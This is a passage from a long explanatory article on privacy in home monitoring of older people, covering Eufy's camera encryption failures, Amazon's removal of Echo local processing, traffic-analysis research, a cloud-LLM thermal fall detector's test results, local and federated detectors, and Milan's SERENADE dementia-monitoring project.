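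Journalists at the technology site The Verge watched live video from Eufy cameras on the other side of the United States, using the ordinary media player VLC and no password. Viewers needed the stream's web address. gHacks' *Anker Confirms Eufy Cameras Not Fully Encrypted, Raising Concerns* notes that, by the time of one of The Verge's articles, the journalists could see video only after someone had pressed a button on the camera. These conditions made casual spying harder, but Eufy had told customers that nobody else could watch.

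### An alert with a picture exports raw data

Eufy responded on 29 November. It told Android Central that by default its cameras sent text-only notifications and uploaded no thumbnails (*Security researcher says Eufy has a big security problem*). Moore had switched on the option to include a picture. In a statement to customers, Eufy said that an AWS server held these previews briefly, encrypted them and then deleted them automatically. The company maintained that all facial recognition took place on the user's device.

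The explanation about thumbnails is plausible. A daughter's phone may be anywhere, so a notification normally reaches it through servers outside the home. A text alert such as "Someone is at the door" sends only a few words, but if the notification includes a picture, the picture has to leave the home too. Eufy's system stored it on a server for the phone to collect. A camera can therefore do all its analysis locally and still send raw sensor data out of the home, because the alert includes the frame it analysed.

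However, the explanation does not account for Moore's report that thumbnails were still online after he had deleted the recordings, or that two separate systems shared a facial recognition ID. Eufy could also have made the previews unreadable to itself. It used server-side encryption, in which the server encrypts the files it stores and the company normally controls the keys. With end-to-end encryption, the camera would encrypt the picture with a key held only on the family's phones, and the server would pass on a file it could not open.

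A son who receives the alert "Possible fall in the bathroom" has good reason to want a picture. He could see at once whether his mother was on the floor or had dropped a towel, and he would make fewer wasted journeys. After the third false alarm, he might turn on pictures in his app without thinking of it as a change to her privacy. The first picture could show her undressed and hurt. Some care products send clips out for review, also largely to check whether an alarm is real.

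Eufy still uploads previews for picture alerts, but it now tells customers so. The Mozilla Foundation's reviewer, who examined the S350 indoor camera, could not find out how long the company keeps the previews. The reviewer recommends text-only notifications, which are a sensible choice for anyone who can tolerate the false alarms.

### The withdrawn promises and the settlement

gHacks reported that Eufy's first response to the bad publicity included deleting some statements from its privacy policy. This made the policy more accurate for new customers but did not help people who had already put a camera in their home because of the old wording.

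Shortly before Christmas, The Verge told Anker it would publish a story about the company's failure to answer questions. Anker then admitted that its cameras were not natively end-to-end encrypted, and that they could and did produce unencrypted streams for Eufy's web portal. MacRumors' *Anker Admits Eufy Cameras Did Not Offer End-to-End Encryption as Promised* (2023) covered the admission at the end of January. According to the part of The Verge's report reproduced on Slashdot, Anker said it had encrypted all requests from the portal and was moving every camera to WebRTC, a streaming method that encrypts live video by default.

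The Attorney General of New York, Letitia James, investigated after Moore's disclosure. In early 2025, three companies that distributed the cameras, Fantasia Trading, Power Mobile Life and Smart Innovation, settled for $450,000. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, the investigation found that some video travelled without end-to-end encryption. Anyone with the right web address could open an active stream, and an outsider could work out some of those addresses. The investigation also found that the companies had not tested their products enough to notice these weaknesses.

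Under the settlement, the companies must run a security programme that protects customers' data and develop software using secure methods, with third-party testing. They must also run regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, to find vulnerabilities, and must improve the encryption of stored and transmitted video.

These requirements are useful, but they are about security. None of the terms Hunton lists requires the companies to keep images in the home or gives customers a way to check whether they do. The listed findings also don't settle the dispute over facial recognition data. More than two years had passed since Moore's first tweet, which could be most of the time a resident in her late eighties spends living with a monitoring system.

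### Amazon withdraws a local option

A promise of local processing can also be true when a customer buys a device and become false later. Amazon's Echo smart speakers normally send the user's voice to Amazon's servers. On a few models, owners could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" to have the speaker process the sound itself. In March 2025 Amazon emailed the people affected that it would remove this setting on 28 March. Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option, will send your Echo voice recordings* (2025) quotes the email, in which Amazon attributed the change to new generative AI features "that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

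The option was only ever available on three models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in the United States with the language set to English. TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices* summarises a podcast on which the journalist Jennifer Pattison Tuohy explained that, even with the option turned on, the speaker sent Amazon a text transcript of each command. If a woman asked for a reminder to take her heart tablets, the setting kept the recording at home, including any hoarseness or slurring in her voice and any background sound, but Amazon still received the words.

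Amazon defended removing the setting by saying that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it, according to UNB's *Amazon to end little-used echo privacy feature that prevented voice recording transfers*. This is weak evidence that customers didn't care, since most Echo owners couldn't use the setting with their model or language, and others may never have found it. But the case does show how easily a company can drop a protection that only a small minority uses, and frail older people who want local processing are a small minority of smart speaker customers.

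Amazon told BGR (*You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*) that customers can still choose not to have their recordings saved. This protects them less than local processing would, because the recording still leaves the home. According to The Conversation (2025), this setting also disables the features that personalise the speaker's answers.

Suppose a son had put one of these speakers beside his mother's bed so that she could call for help, and had chosen the local setting because she didn't want strangers to hear her. On 28 March the speaker looked and sounded the same as the day before. Amazon's email would have gone to the account holder, probably the son. If he ignored it, his mother would have gone on living with a device she had not agreed to. A family or care agency that relies on local processing therefore needs a commitment about future updates as well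 as a description of the present software, and needs to know what will happen to the service if the resident refuses a change.

### How outsiders can test a claim

The most direct test is to record the traffic that leaves the device. The tester connects the camera through a computer or router that logs every transmission, uses each feature in turn and checks where the data go and how much is sent. Moore used a simpler method for one of his findings. He found the address of a thumbnail with a web browser's inspection tool, pasted it into another browser and saw the picture.

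Mozilla Foundation's reviewer captured the S350's traffic and found which countries the servers were in, but could not explain all of the traffic. In privacy mode, the S350 turns its lens away and switches off its camera and microphone. It still contacted AWS but did not appear to send sound or video. It also looked up Facebook's internet address, although neither the camera nor the app seemed to have any Facebook feature. The reviewer suspected that Eufy had reused some of Facebook's code but could not confirm this, and the company did not respond to a request for comment.

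The reviewer had to write "does not appear" because encryption hid the content. A large, steady upload is probably video, but a small one could be a thumbnail, a software check or a list of times when someone walked past. The test also covers only the days it ran and the features the tester triggered. If a camera uploads pictures only after it detects a fall, somebody has to stage a fall to observe the upload. A later software update could also change the result.

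A cruder test is to disconnect the router and see whether the system still detects what it should. If a fall detector sounds an alarm in the room without an internet connection, it can do the analysis locally, though it might still store the pictures and upload them when the connection returns. The Mozilla Foundation's reviewer recommends permanently blocking the S350's internet access at the router, which doesn't completely disable the camera. That works for an owner who looks through recordings later, but a resident who has fallen needs the alert to reach someone outside the home.

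Open code allows programmers to read what the device should do before it does it, including in rare cases that a traffic test would miss. But the published code may not be what the device runs. Outsiders can compile the code and compare the result with the installed software only if the manufacturer makes both available. The device's code also doesn't show what happens to a picture on the company's server. Volunteers may be interested in reading the code for a widely used camera, but the maker of a fall detector with 2,000 customers will probably need to pay someone to do it.

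An audit gives a specialist access that the public doesn't have, perhaps including the servers and the staff, but its findings apply only to what the auditor examined. In the statement defending its thumbnails, Eufy also cited certification under ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, which concern how an organisation manages security and privacy, and under ETSI 303645, a standard for connected consumer devices. An organisation can have good procedures for managing security while one of its web portals produces unencrypted streams. A family should therefore ask who paid for the audit and whether it tested the claim that raw data stay in the home, using the software version the family will receive.

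Hardware attestation, a signed statement of which program a device is running, prevents a supplier from showing one program to an auditor and installing another. It would not have helped Eufy's customers much, because it would have confirmed that Moore's doorbell was running genuine Eufy software, and that software sent the thumbnails.

Most families will realistically need someone they trust to carry out these checks. Unlike a daughter buying one camera, a council or health service that orders several thousand devices could make its contract conditional on open code, repeated traffic tests and notice of any change. New York's investigators were also able to examine the companies' testing procedures, which couldn't be judged from the traffic, but they stepped in only after Moore had gone public.

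### What encrypted traffic reveals

Even if a system passes all these tests and sends out only short, properly encrypted messages, their timing and size can reveal information. If a gateway sends a message whenever the resident goes to the bathroom, an observer who can't read the message still learns when she went.

In 2016 and 2017, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues at Princeton University showed that an internet provider, which sees only a household's combined traffic, could infer which types of device were in the home. They separated the traffic into streams and examined the rate of each stream and the internet names the devices looked up. Much of the later work relied on machine learning and on having similar devices for training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) lists one system that recognised users' activities from the encrypted Wi-Fi traffic of 23 devices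 in a laboratory. Another identified device events from traffic inside a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel meant to hide such information.

In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a curious neighbour with ordinary computing skills could do this. With the residents' consent, they spent three weeks monitoring the wireless traffic of a five-room flat containing about a dozen devices. They used three Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) with Wi-Fi antennas, free software and simple scripts. They didn't decrypt anything and kept only the length of each encrypted message.

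The researchers first identified the devices. Part of a device's hardware address identifies its manufacturer, and some devices broadcast their model names over Bluetooth. When the residents set up new devices, the phone apps transmitted the household's Wi-Fi password in plain text. The researchers then plotted traffic over time. One phone was silent until 05:00, nearly idle until 09:00 and busy for the next hour and a half. They also compared signal strength at the three antennas, which let them roughly locate a device and follow the phone between areas of the flat.

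The researchers reconstructed an overnight visit by two guests from the traffic of the guests' phones. One arrived at about 21:00 and the other an hour later. Everyone had settled down by 02:00, but the first guest was using a phone at 04:00. Both left shortly before noon. Neither guest had to use any of the flat's smart devices to appear in this record. A care worker with a phone in her pocket or a resident's friend staying the night would leave a similar trace.

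The experiment covered only one flat, and the antennas stood in its living room. A real neighbour would receive weaker signals through thicker walls. The simple method also could not be used to identify what the light bulb and the motion and climate sensors were doing, though Roszeitis and colleagues point to more sophisticated work that can. The phone was the most revealing device, so a resident with a smartphone and no sensors is already exposed to some extent. Many residents in their eighties use a phone less than these participants did, so sensors would add more to their exposure.

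Local processing helps against an observer on the internet because it makes the outgoing messages small enough to disguise with little extra data. A gateway could send exactly one kilobyte every minute, filled with meaningless data when there was nothing to report. This would use about 1.4 megabytes a day and delay an alert by a minute at most. Disguising video the same way would require uploading continuously at the full rate, around 11 gigabytes a day for a modest stream of one megabit per second. A daily summary is even easier to disguise, since the gateway can send it at the same time every morning.

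None of this stops the neighbour from picking up the sensors' signals, because a wireless motion sensor has to transmit to the gateway before any processing can happen, and radio waves go through walls. To prevent this, the sensors would need to send disguised signals at regular intervals, which would drain their batteries much faster. Wired sensors avoid the problem, but few families will want to run cables through an old person's flat. For most residents, the neighbour is probably a smaller worry than the company or the family. This may be different in sheltered housing, where the person next door could be a member of staff.

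### Apple's reported camera

Apple is reportedly working on a camera whose alerts would contain no picture. *Apple is reportedly building a smart home camera that won't record video* (Tate, 2026) describes a device that uses AI to analyse activity in the home without filming it. The reports come from Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who specialises in Apple's unannounced products. On 7 October 2026, MacRumors' *Apple's Own Home Security Camera Still Coming Next Year* (2026) relayed his clarification that the camera was still due in 2027 and was separate from those Apple is developing with LG.

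*苹果，正研发不“录像”的摄像头* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of Apple's camera, code-named J450. It is a small metal cylinder like an oversized lip balm. It takes pictures at a low frame rate and uses face recognition to tell which member of the family has entered a room or left the house, and it can also recognise pets. The user receives only a written description. Apple may use an image sensor that does the recognition on its own chip, as Sony's IMX500 series does, so the image need not leave the chip. But it is not clear whether all the processing will happen on the device. Barr (2026), in *Apple’s Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test*, expects a separate home hub to do it and argues that only tests of the finished product can show how private it is.

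To check the claim, outsiders would first need to know where the description is generated. If the sensor chip can output only text or labels, engineers could confirm this by taking the camera apart, and no software update could make it send pictures. If the chip passes images to a hub or to Apple's servers, the guarantee depends on software that Apple can change, as Amazon changed the Echo's. A traffic test would reveal a continuous stream of images, since 200 descriptions of 100 characters come to only about 20 kilobytes a day, but an occasional small picture would be hard to spot.

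Apple would also have to say who can read the text. Android Authority reports that the camera will work with a new home security and monitoring service, so the company's staff or a contractor may receive some descriptions. Apple could encrypt the text end to end for the family's own devices, as it says it does with saved text from the audio features of its latest watches, but a monitoring service must be able to read an alert to act on it.

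Even if Apple proves everything it is reported to be planning, the camera's written descriptions would reveal a great deal in a care setting. Because the camera recognises faces, they could include "Margaret went into the kitchen at 02:14" or "The carer left at 09:40". A son can search a year of such sentences far more easily than a year of video. Gurman's own reservation is that a family will want footage as evidence after a burglary. The same problem would arise if a description had a care worker pushing a resident, or the resident leaving the gas on again. Neither would have a recording to show that the description was wrong.

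## A thermal fall detector that sends clips to a cloud model

Apple's camera is not yet on sale, but the company Senecta has already tested a similar fall detector, in which an AI model examines a short recording and answers in words. Senecta's thermal camera cannot show a face, but the model runs in Google's cloud, so recordings have to leave the home before the model can check them for a fall.

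*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, October 2026) describes the prototype and its tests. Both authors are founders of Senecta, which is developing the service for home care agencies and paid for the study. They report several results unfavourable to their product, which makes the study more believable. But they and their team also staged the falls at home, labelled the recordings and decided which hours to leave out.

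### From a thump to "Are you okay?"

The prototype has run in one room, a bedroom with a desk, since September 2026. Its thermal camera takes almost nine pictures a second, each 160 × 120 pixels, and its microphone records the room's sound. Both stream continuously to a server.

A simple program called the wake gate picks out moments that might be a fall. It scores how far a sudden sound rises above the room's usual noise and how much of the thermal picture has changed, then multiplies the two scores. The gate triggers if the product is high enough and the sound and movement came within two seconds of each other. A very large movement can also trigger it in silence.

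The system then cuts a clip that starts three seconds before the wake and normally ends 15 seconds after it. Software turns the temperatures into a colour video, adds the sound and sends both in one request to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that accepts video and sound as well as text. Nobody has trained the model on this room or sensor. The model returns where the person ended up, whether they fell, and a short explanation. If the person landed on furniture, Senecta's software overrides a "fall" verdict, because people often sit down heavily. After any other "fall" verdict, a speaker in the room plays the question "Are you okay?"

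Junca and Junca evaluated only the model's output and did not measure how often the gate misses a fall, so their detection figures apply only to falls whose clips reached the model. A quiet, slow collapse in a room where people are already moving about would not trigger the gate.

The gate limits what Google receives, but the server still archives every minute of raw sensor data, including sound, whether or not the gate activates. Low resolution is a separate safeguard from local processing, because it limits what a recording can show rather than who can get it. Senecta's prototype relies on low resolution, which does not protect the sound its microphone records. Junca and Junca will not release the home recordings because they contain private conversations.

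The founders have already used this archive in a way they hadn't planned. On 6 September the team staged nine falls but left the session out of the project's records. The founders rediscovered it when they saw that the model had flagged four of the falls. This did no harm because the people who fell were from the company, but in an older woman's bedroom, the same search could reveal falls she had decided to keep to herself.

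### What the model caught in the laboratory

For the laboratory test, Junca and Junca used public recordings of six adults aged 27 to 37, who staged 15 types of fall in front of a thermal sensor with only 32 × 24 pixels. They located 438 falls and extracted 563 other segments, in which people walked, sat, lay still or got up from the floor. They developed the prompt without looking at the recordings of two of the six people, so they could not have tailored it to those recordings.

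The model caught 69% of these two people's falls (97 of 140). Across all six people, it raised no false alarm in 499 stretches without a fall, 315 of which showed someone lying on the floor and getting up.

Both figures exclude the recordings of falls from a bed. The model detected none of those 24 falls, and it reported 12 falls when someone was only lying down on the bed. At this resolution, a person on the bed and a person on the floor appear a few rows of pixels apart. The exclusion matters because, as Junca and Junca acknowledge, older people often fall at night and beside furniture.

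In 87 of the 135 other falls that the model missed, its explanation described a controlled movement such as crouching or kneeling. The performers usually got up within seconds, which made this mistake easier to make. The model caught 77% of falls when the person was still on the floor at the end of the clip, but 62% when they were back on their feet. It might therefore do better with an injured resident, who would stay down. But older people's real falls are often slower than staged ones, and slow falls from a crouch were among those the model handled worst.

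### 76 hours in an occupied home

The home recordings cover eight days. After removing the staged falls and the tests of the spoken question, Junca and Junca had 76 hours of recordings of ordinary life. The gate produced 395 clips from those hours, and the model reported no fall in any of them.

Seeing no false alarms in 76 hours does not rule them out. If they occur at random, at an average rate of *r* a day, the chance of seeing none in *T* days is e^(−*rT*). The usual 95% interval has its upper limit where this chance drops to 2.5%, which happens when *rT* = 3.69. Since 76 hours is 3.17 days, *r* could be as high as 3.69 ÷ 3.17, or about 1.2 false alarms a day, which is more than 400 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but three days of recording is too short to show that.

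The real uncertainty is somewhat larger. On the afternoon of 11 September, the model reported a fall when someone dropped behind the bed and came back on all fours. The founders excluded that afternoon because they remembered testing the spoken question, but no recorded answer confirms the test, and they looked into it only because the model had reported a fall. Counting the afternoon as ordinary life would give one false alarm in 80 hours and raise the upper limit to about 1.7 a day. A warm body was also in view in only 10% of the pictures, and a resident who spent most of the day in the room would give the model many more chances to be wrong.

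The clips reduce residents' privacy even when no alarm follows. The system sent 395 clips in 76 hours, or about 125 a day. If each lasts a typical 18 seconds, Google receives around 37 minutes of heat video and sound from the bedroom on a day when nothing is wrong. The gate tends to select moments when people are moving and making noise, so the clips are quite likely to include a visitor, an argument or a care worker at work. A daughter who saw no alerts on her phone could easily assume that nothing had left the house. Junca and Junca recognise that a commercial service would need the residents' informed consent and a data-processing agreement, and in some places the consent of everyone whose voice it records.

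The model caught four of the nine staged falls that the home camera could see. With so few falls, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. The model flagged none of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor, although the team had simulated a person lying there for about 20 minutes. Senecta's prompt covers a collapse but not its aftermath, which is a serious gap. In Fleming and Brayne's study of people over 90, which Junca and Junca cite, about 80% of those who fell were unable to get up without help after at least one fall, and three in ten lay on the floor for an hour or more. The founders suggest asking the model separately whether someone is on the floor now.

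Relying on the cloud can also delay the response. Results took more than 21 seconds to arrive for half of the home clips, and more than 74 seconds for one in ten. For part of the study, Google's service took minutes to respond or did not respond at all.

### One sentence in the prompt

Many of the missed falls resulted from the last of the three sentences in Senecta's prompt, where the team told the model that someone who goes out of view, for instance behind furniture, has not fallen. The team wrote that sentence for a camera that stood low behind a bed. With an earlier prompt, the model had inferred falls that it could not see and had also reported people as fallen when they lay down on purpose.

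The model applied the new rule literally. When someone fell along the edge of the picture, its explanation often described a person losing balance and then concluded that this did not count as a fall. Without that rule, it caught 83% of the two people's laboratory falls instead of 69%, and all nine visible falls at home instead of four. It also caught 13 of 15 falls that ended out of the camera's view. Sound probably helped, since with the earlier prompt the model caught ten of these 15 falls with sound and five without. Removing the microphone would therefore protect conversations but might make the system miss some falls.

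Deleting the sentence also made the model report both deliberate lie-downs as falls. A family worried about broken hips might accept that, but a woman who exercises on her bedroom carpet might not. The model still raised no false alarms in ordinary life, although Junca and Junca checked only 73 of the 395 clips without the sentence. By the same calculation as before, the true rate could be as high as six false alarms a day.

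The resident cannot see this sentence, and no test of network traffic would reveal it. She also does not control which model processes it. Given the same request, Gemini 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash detected 86%, 80% and 69% of the two people's laboratory falls, respectively. A supplier that followed Google's updates from 3.5 to 3.8 would have lost about a fifth of its detections without any change to the device in the bedroom.

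Junca and Junca recommend asking the model only for observations, such as where the person ended up, and putting the rules for each room in ordinary code. This would make the rules easier to inspect and more consistent. When they repeated identical requests, the model changed 4% of its laboratory verdicts.

### How many pixels a detector needs

Low resolution is a useful safeguard only if the detector still works. Junca and Junca averaged blocks of pixels to imitate coarser sensors. The model's detection rate fell from 69% at 32 × 24 pixels to 48% at 16 × 12 and 34% at 8 × 6. In the home, it caught none of the nine visible falls at 8 × 6. The coarser pictures caused few extra false alarms. They mostly made the model miss falls, because a few warm blocks near the edge look like somebody leaving the picture. Real cheap sensors produce noisier pictures than the averaged ones from a good sensor,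 so they would probably do worse.

The camera in the home had 19,200 pixels, 25 times as many as the laboratory sensor. A family told that a sensor is thermal should therefore ask how many pixels it has.

A specialised model can manage with far fewer pixels. In *TaFall*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on thermal recordings of staged falls. It caught 98% of falls at the sensor's full 80 × 62 pixels and 96% when they reduced the picture to 20 × 15. They used different falls from Senecta's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference in results is large. Much of Gemini's decline at low resolution may be due to its lack of training on such pictures.

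TaFall first estimates the positions of the person's joints from the blur that a slow thermal sensor produces when something moves. It also learns to judge balance. To create the training data, Li and colleagues used accurate body positions from a motion-capture system to calculate how far the point on the floor directly below the person's centre of mass was from the edge of the area their feet covered. They counted the distance as positive if the point was inside that area and negative if it was outside, which meant the person was losing balance.

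This is a clever way to detect falls, but it shows that low resolution is a limited privacy safeguard. Software can work out posture and balance from an image that looks like a smudge to a person, so a coarse picture protects a resident less from software than from a human viewer.

### Two small detectors and a false alarm every hour or two

Junca and Junca compared Gemini with two conventional detectors. The first is a hand-written descent rule, which reports a fall when the top of the largest warm shape drops quickly and stays down. The second uses boosted trees, a collection of simple decision rules learned from examples, and works from 23 measurements of the warm shape, such as its height and width. Both need so little computing power that a home gateway could probably run them, although Junca and Junca tested them only on recordings.

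| Detector | Laboratory: falls caught (two held-out people) | Home: visible falls caught | Home: ordinary clips wrongly reported as falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompt as deployed | 69% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 395 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, one sentence removed | 83% | 9 of 9 | 0 of 73 |
| Descent rule | 94% | 7 of 9 | 76 of 395 |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 6 of 9 | 45 of 395 |

The conventional detectors were clearly better than Gemini in the laboratory. At home they also caught more of the visible falls than Gemini did with the deployed prompt, but the descent rule raised 23.9 false alarms a day and the boosted trees 14.2, more than any household would tolerate. The laboratory tests did not reveal this problem, since each detector had wrongly reported a fall in only about 1% of the stretches without one.

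On these figures, a family can send about 37 minutes of bedroom recordings to Google every day and get few false alarms, or keep the recordings at home and get a false alarm every hour or two. False alarms that frequent may lead a tired relative to turn on picture alerts, which would send raw data out of the home anyway, as Eufy's thumbnails did.

The comparison is rather unfair to the local detectors. They were trained on data from a sensor on a laboratory wall, then used without adjustment with a different camera that stood low behind a bed for most of the week. Training them on recordings from the room might have removed many of the false alarms, but Junca and Junca did not try this.

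The two approaches could also be combined, with the boosted trees running in the home and selecting which clips to send. Google would then receive about 14 ordinary clips a day instead of 125, but the three visible falls out of nine that the trees missed would not be sent. The founders did not test this arrangement either, and it would achieve little unless Senecta also stopped archiving everything on its server.

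If some clips still have to go out, the resident needs a record of them. Zhou (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, proposes a log of every call to an outside service, stating the reason, the data sent, the service used, the result and whether the user agreed. A resident, or someone acting for her, could then see, for example, that 14 clips went out on Tuesday. The log would protect her better if the home also kept copies, so that she could check what the clips showed, but she might prefer to delete those recordings. Zhou also warns that local systems are "not inherently safer", since people can misconfigure them or abuse their access.

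### A specialised detector in care rooms

TaFall is the strongest evidence that this choice may not last. Li and colleagues trained and tested it on 3,005 falls that 35 volunteers aged 20 to 39 staged in a laboratory, a meeting room and a clinical simulation room. They then ran it for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities, and its false alarm rate there was 0.00126%.

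The percentage is a share of the detector's decisions, so the number of false alarms a day depends on how often it decides. With somebody always in view, one decision a minute would mean a false alarm about every 55 days, and one a second would mean roughly one false alarm a day. TaFall processes 20 pictures a second. A decision on each would mean about 22 false alarms a day, which is close to the rate for Senecta's descent rule.

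The 27-day trial also measured only false alarms, not whether the detector would catch a resident's real fall. In a separate bathroom test with the same strict settings, the detector caught all 25 falls that the team staged during showering.

The sensor unit costs about $18, but it sends its pictures over Wi-Fi to a laptop with a powerful graphics card. A family could keep such a laptop at home, so local processing is already possible for those willing to pay for it. Li and colleagues plan a smaller version for cheaper devices. In the meantime, they suggest that thermal pictures are private enough to stream to a computing centre. Low resolution, a privacy safeguard, would then become a reason to process the pictures outside the home.

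### A camera that discards its colour pictures

*Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (Ramesh, Rathika and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does all its analysis on a small computer board. A stereo camera supplies a colour picture and a depth picture, which records how far away each point is. Software uses the colour picture to find the person, then discards that picture. It estimates the positions of 15 joints from the depth picture, and a small classifier uses these to decide whether the person is falling. No picture has to leave the device, although the depth picture still shows the shape of the body while the board processes it.

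The board processes at most 4.5 pictures a second, so a fall that lasts one second would appear in only four or five. In a test on a recording, the software found the person in 125 of 175 pictures. It missed the person mainly towards the end, during the fall. The team had trained this part of the system on pictures of crowds, in which presumably few people are lying down.

Shrinking the classifier to fit the board did more damage. Rounding its numbers from 32 bits to 8 cut its accuracy from 96.91% to 75.85%. The test set contained 453 pictures of falls and 1,423 others, so a detector that never reported a fall would have the same accuracy. The match may be a coincidence, but the figure provides no evidence that the compressed classifier can detect falls. Ramesh and colleagues leave improving accuracy and testing in places where older people receive care to future work.

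### Larger vision models inside the home

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, has instead used a vision-language model, which takes in pictures or video and answers in text. *Xiaomi MiMo-VL-Miloco Technical Report* (Jiaze Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 7 billion parameters designed for home cameras. Anyone can download it, and at four bits per parameter it would take up about 3.5 GB, which a good home computer can handle.

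In Xiaomi's own tests, the model recognised five everyday activities better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading cloud model at the time. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 98.3 out of 100 for watching television, against Gemini's 93.8, and 90.5 for using a phone, against 81.9. A model in the home can therefore beat a cloud model at tasks it was trained for. But the activities, which also included working out and playing esports, did not include falls. Volunteers performed them following set instructions, and Xiaomi's team does not report how fast the model runs on home hardware.

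Like Apple's reported camera, such a model could also be used to send messages that reveal private details without a picture, for example that the resident had watched television for nine hours.

Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, tested openly available vision-language models on fall detection. They assembled 2,697 clips from nine collections of colour video, trained each model on eight collections and tested it on the ninth, to imitate an installation in an unfamiliar place. Their main measure is the chance that a model gives a random clip of a fall a higher score than a random clip without one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The three vision-language models ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 before training and from 0.91 to 0.96 after it. An ordinary video model with 86 million parameters reached 0.95, so a home device may not need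 a model with billions of parameters.

Clips from the new place improved the results further, but only in large numbers. Five clips of falls and five others made little difference to most models, and some models ranked clips slightly worse afterwards. A full set of local training clips improved all six models that Ryu and Jung tested. However, somebody has to watch and label these clips, and few families will have many recordings of falls.

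A model that ranks clips well still needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and the vision-language models' results were sensitive to where the researchers set it. The models also sometimes detected a new fall in recordings made after one had ended. Ryu and Jung treat this as an error, but it could be useful if the person is still on the floor, given that Gemini flagged nobody who was already there.

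Senecta's founders compared a large cloud model with two very simple detectors, and the gap between them probably won't last. But none of these teams has yet shown that a device can detect older people's real falls, with few false alarms a day, while keeping its recordings at home.

### Learning from many homes without collecting their recordings

Local detectors would improve with examples from many homes, but gathering those examples on a company's server would send out the data that local processing is meant to keep inside the home. Federated learning, which the Toyohashi group plans to use, avoids this because the homes share only model parameters. In each round, every home trains the current shared model on its own data, and the server averages the resulting parameters and sends out the new version.

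In *Toward Dignity-Aware AI*, the Toyohashi group simulated 100 rounds of this with five homes. The data came from wearable motion sensors during staged falls, supplemented with artificial examples. The shared model was 95.2% accurate, with a false positive rate of 3.1%, when every home had a similar mix of data. Accuracy dropped to 88.7% and the false positive rate rose to 7.5% when the mixes differed. Real homes differ, so the second result is more relevant, though it still comes from a simulation. At one decision a minute, that false positive rate would produce 108 false alarms a day. The group also ran the model fast enough for live use on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for AI, so the computing is feasible at home.

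The parameters sent out of the home can reveal some of the data kept there. *Toward Dignity-Aware AI* warns in general terms that information may leak through gradients, which are lists of numbers that show how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error.

A very simple model illustrates the problem. It multiplies each sensor reading in *x* by a weight, adds a constant and converts the result into *p*, the probability of a fall. The label *y* is 1 if there was a fall and 0 if not. After training on a single recording, the gradient is (*p* − *y*)*x* for the weights and *p* − *y* for the constant. The server can divide the first by the second to recover the exact readings. It can also tell whether the resident fell, because *p* − *y* is negative only when *y* is 1. Real models have many layers and learn from many recordings at once, which makes recovering this information much harder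 but does not rule it out.

The Toyohashi group intends to add three defences: encryption, differential privacy (adding random error to the updates) and secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of all the homes' updates. Secure aggregation protects people better when many homes take part. With five homes, a company that controlled four could subtract their updates from the sum to get the fifth household's.

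## SERENADE: storage in the home, analysis outside it

Unlike federated learning, SERENADE, a research project in Milan, sends sensor data out of the home. A computer in each home stores the readings and copies them to an outside server every night. SERENADE's main safeguard is to divide knowledge among several teams, so that most know either who the resident is or what she does at home, but not both.

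The SERENADE researchers are looking for signs that mild cognitive impairment is becoming dementia. People with mild cognitive impairment have more trouble with memory or thinking than others their age but still manage daily life. Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues (2025) report in *The SERENADE project* that it affects 12% to 18% of people over 60. Some people with the impairment never develop dementia. Hospital visits are too infrequent to reveal small changes such as simpler meals or more interrupted sleep, so the team records daily life between visits.

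The University of Milan and the city's Policlinico hospital planned to follow 30 patients living alone, each for a year. Half would have impairments caused by neurodegenerative disease, which usually worsen, and half would have impairments with other causes, which are often stable. The first installations were in summer 2023, according to the university's *SERENADE* page. By the time of the 2025 paper, the team had equipped 18 homes, seven in the neurodegenerative group and 11 in the other.

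Only about 30% of the people invited agreed to take part. Some distrusted the sensors, and some did not want guests to find out about the monitoring. One patient asked the technicians not to put the project's tablet where visitors might see it. This is understandable, but it leaves visitors unaware that the sensors are recording them too.

### From the home to the clinic

Small sensors register when the resident opens the front door, the fridge or the medicine cupboard, and which room she is in. Others measure heat above the cooker and humidity in the shower, and smart plugs record appliance use. A mat under the mattress monitors sleep, a watch counts steps, and a connected toothbrush records brushing. Civitarese and colleagues write that the project uses no cameras or microphones because people would find them too intrusive. However, the tablet on the wall gives a weekly memory and language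 test with spoken answers, so it must have a microphone.

The home gateway runs open-source home-automation software. It saves the readings in a local database and every night sends them, under a code instead of a name, to a telemedicine platform in the hospital's domain. In CNIL's terms, the data go from IN to OUT. Computer scientists at the university analyse the coded data, and the results go to a dashboard that neurologists consult before seeing the patient at six and 12 months.

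SERENADE sends no alerts about the resident, even if she falls, because any intervention might change the behaviour the researchers want to study. It does alert technicians immediately when a sensor disconnects. Some patients and caregivers saw little benefit for themselves, and one patient left the study because the caregiver was tired of repair visits.

### Two codes and five parties

Bettini, Moradbeikie and Civitarese (2025), in *Personal Data Protection in Smart Home Activity Monitoring for Digital Health*, explain how the team tried to keep names and sensor data apart. When the hospital enrols a patient, the system creates two codes: a pseudonym that accompanies the sensor data and an installation number that technicians use to discuss the equipment.

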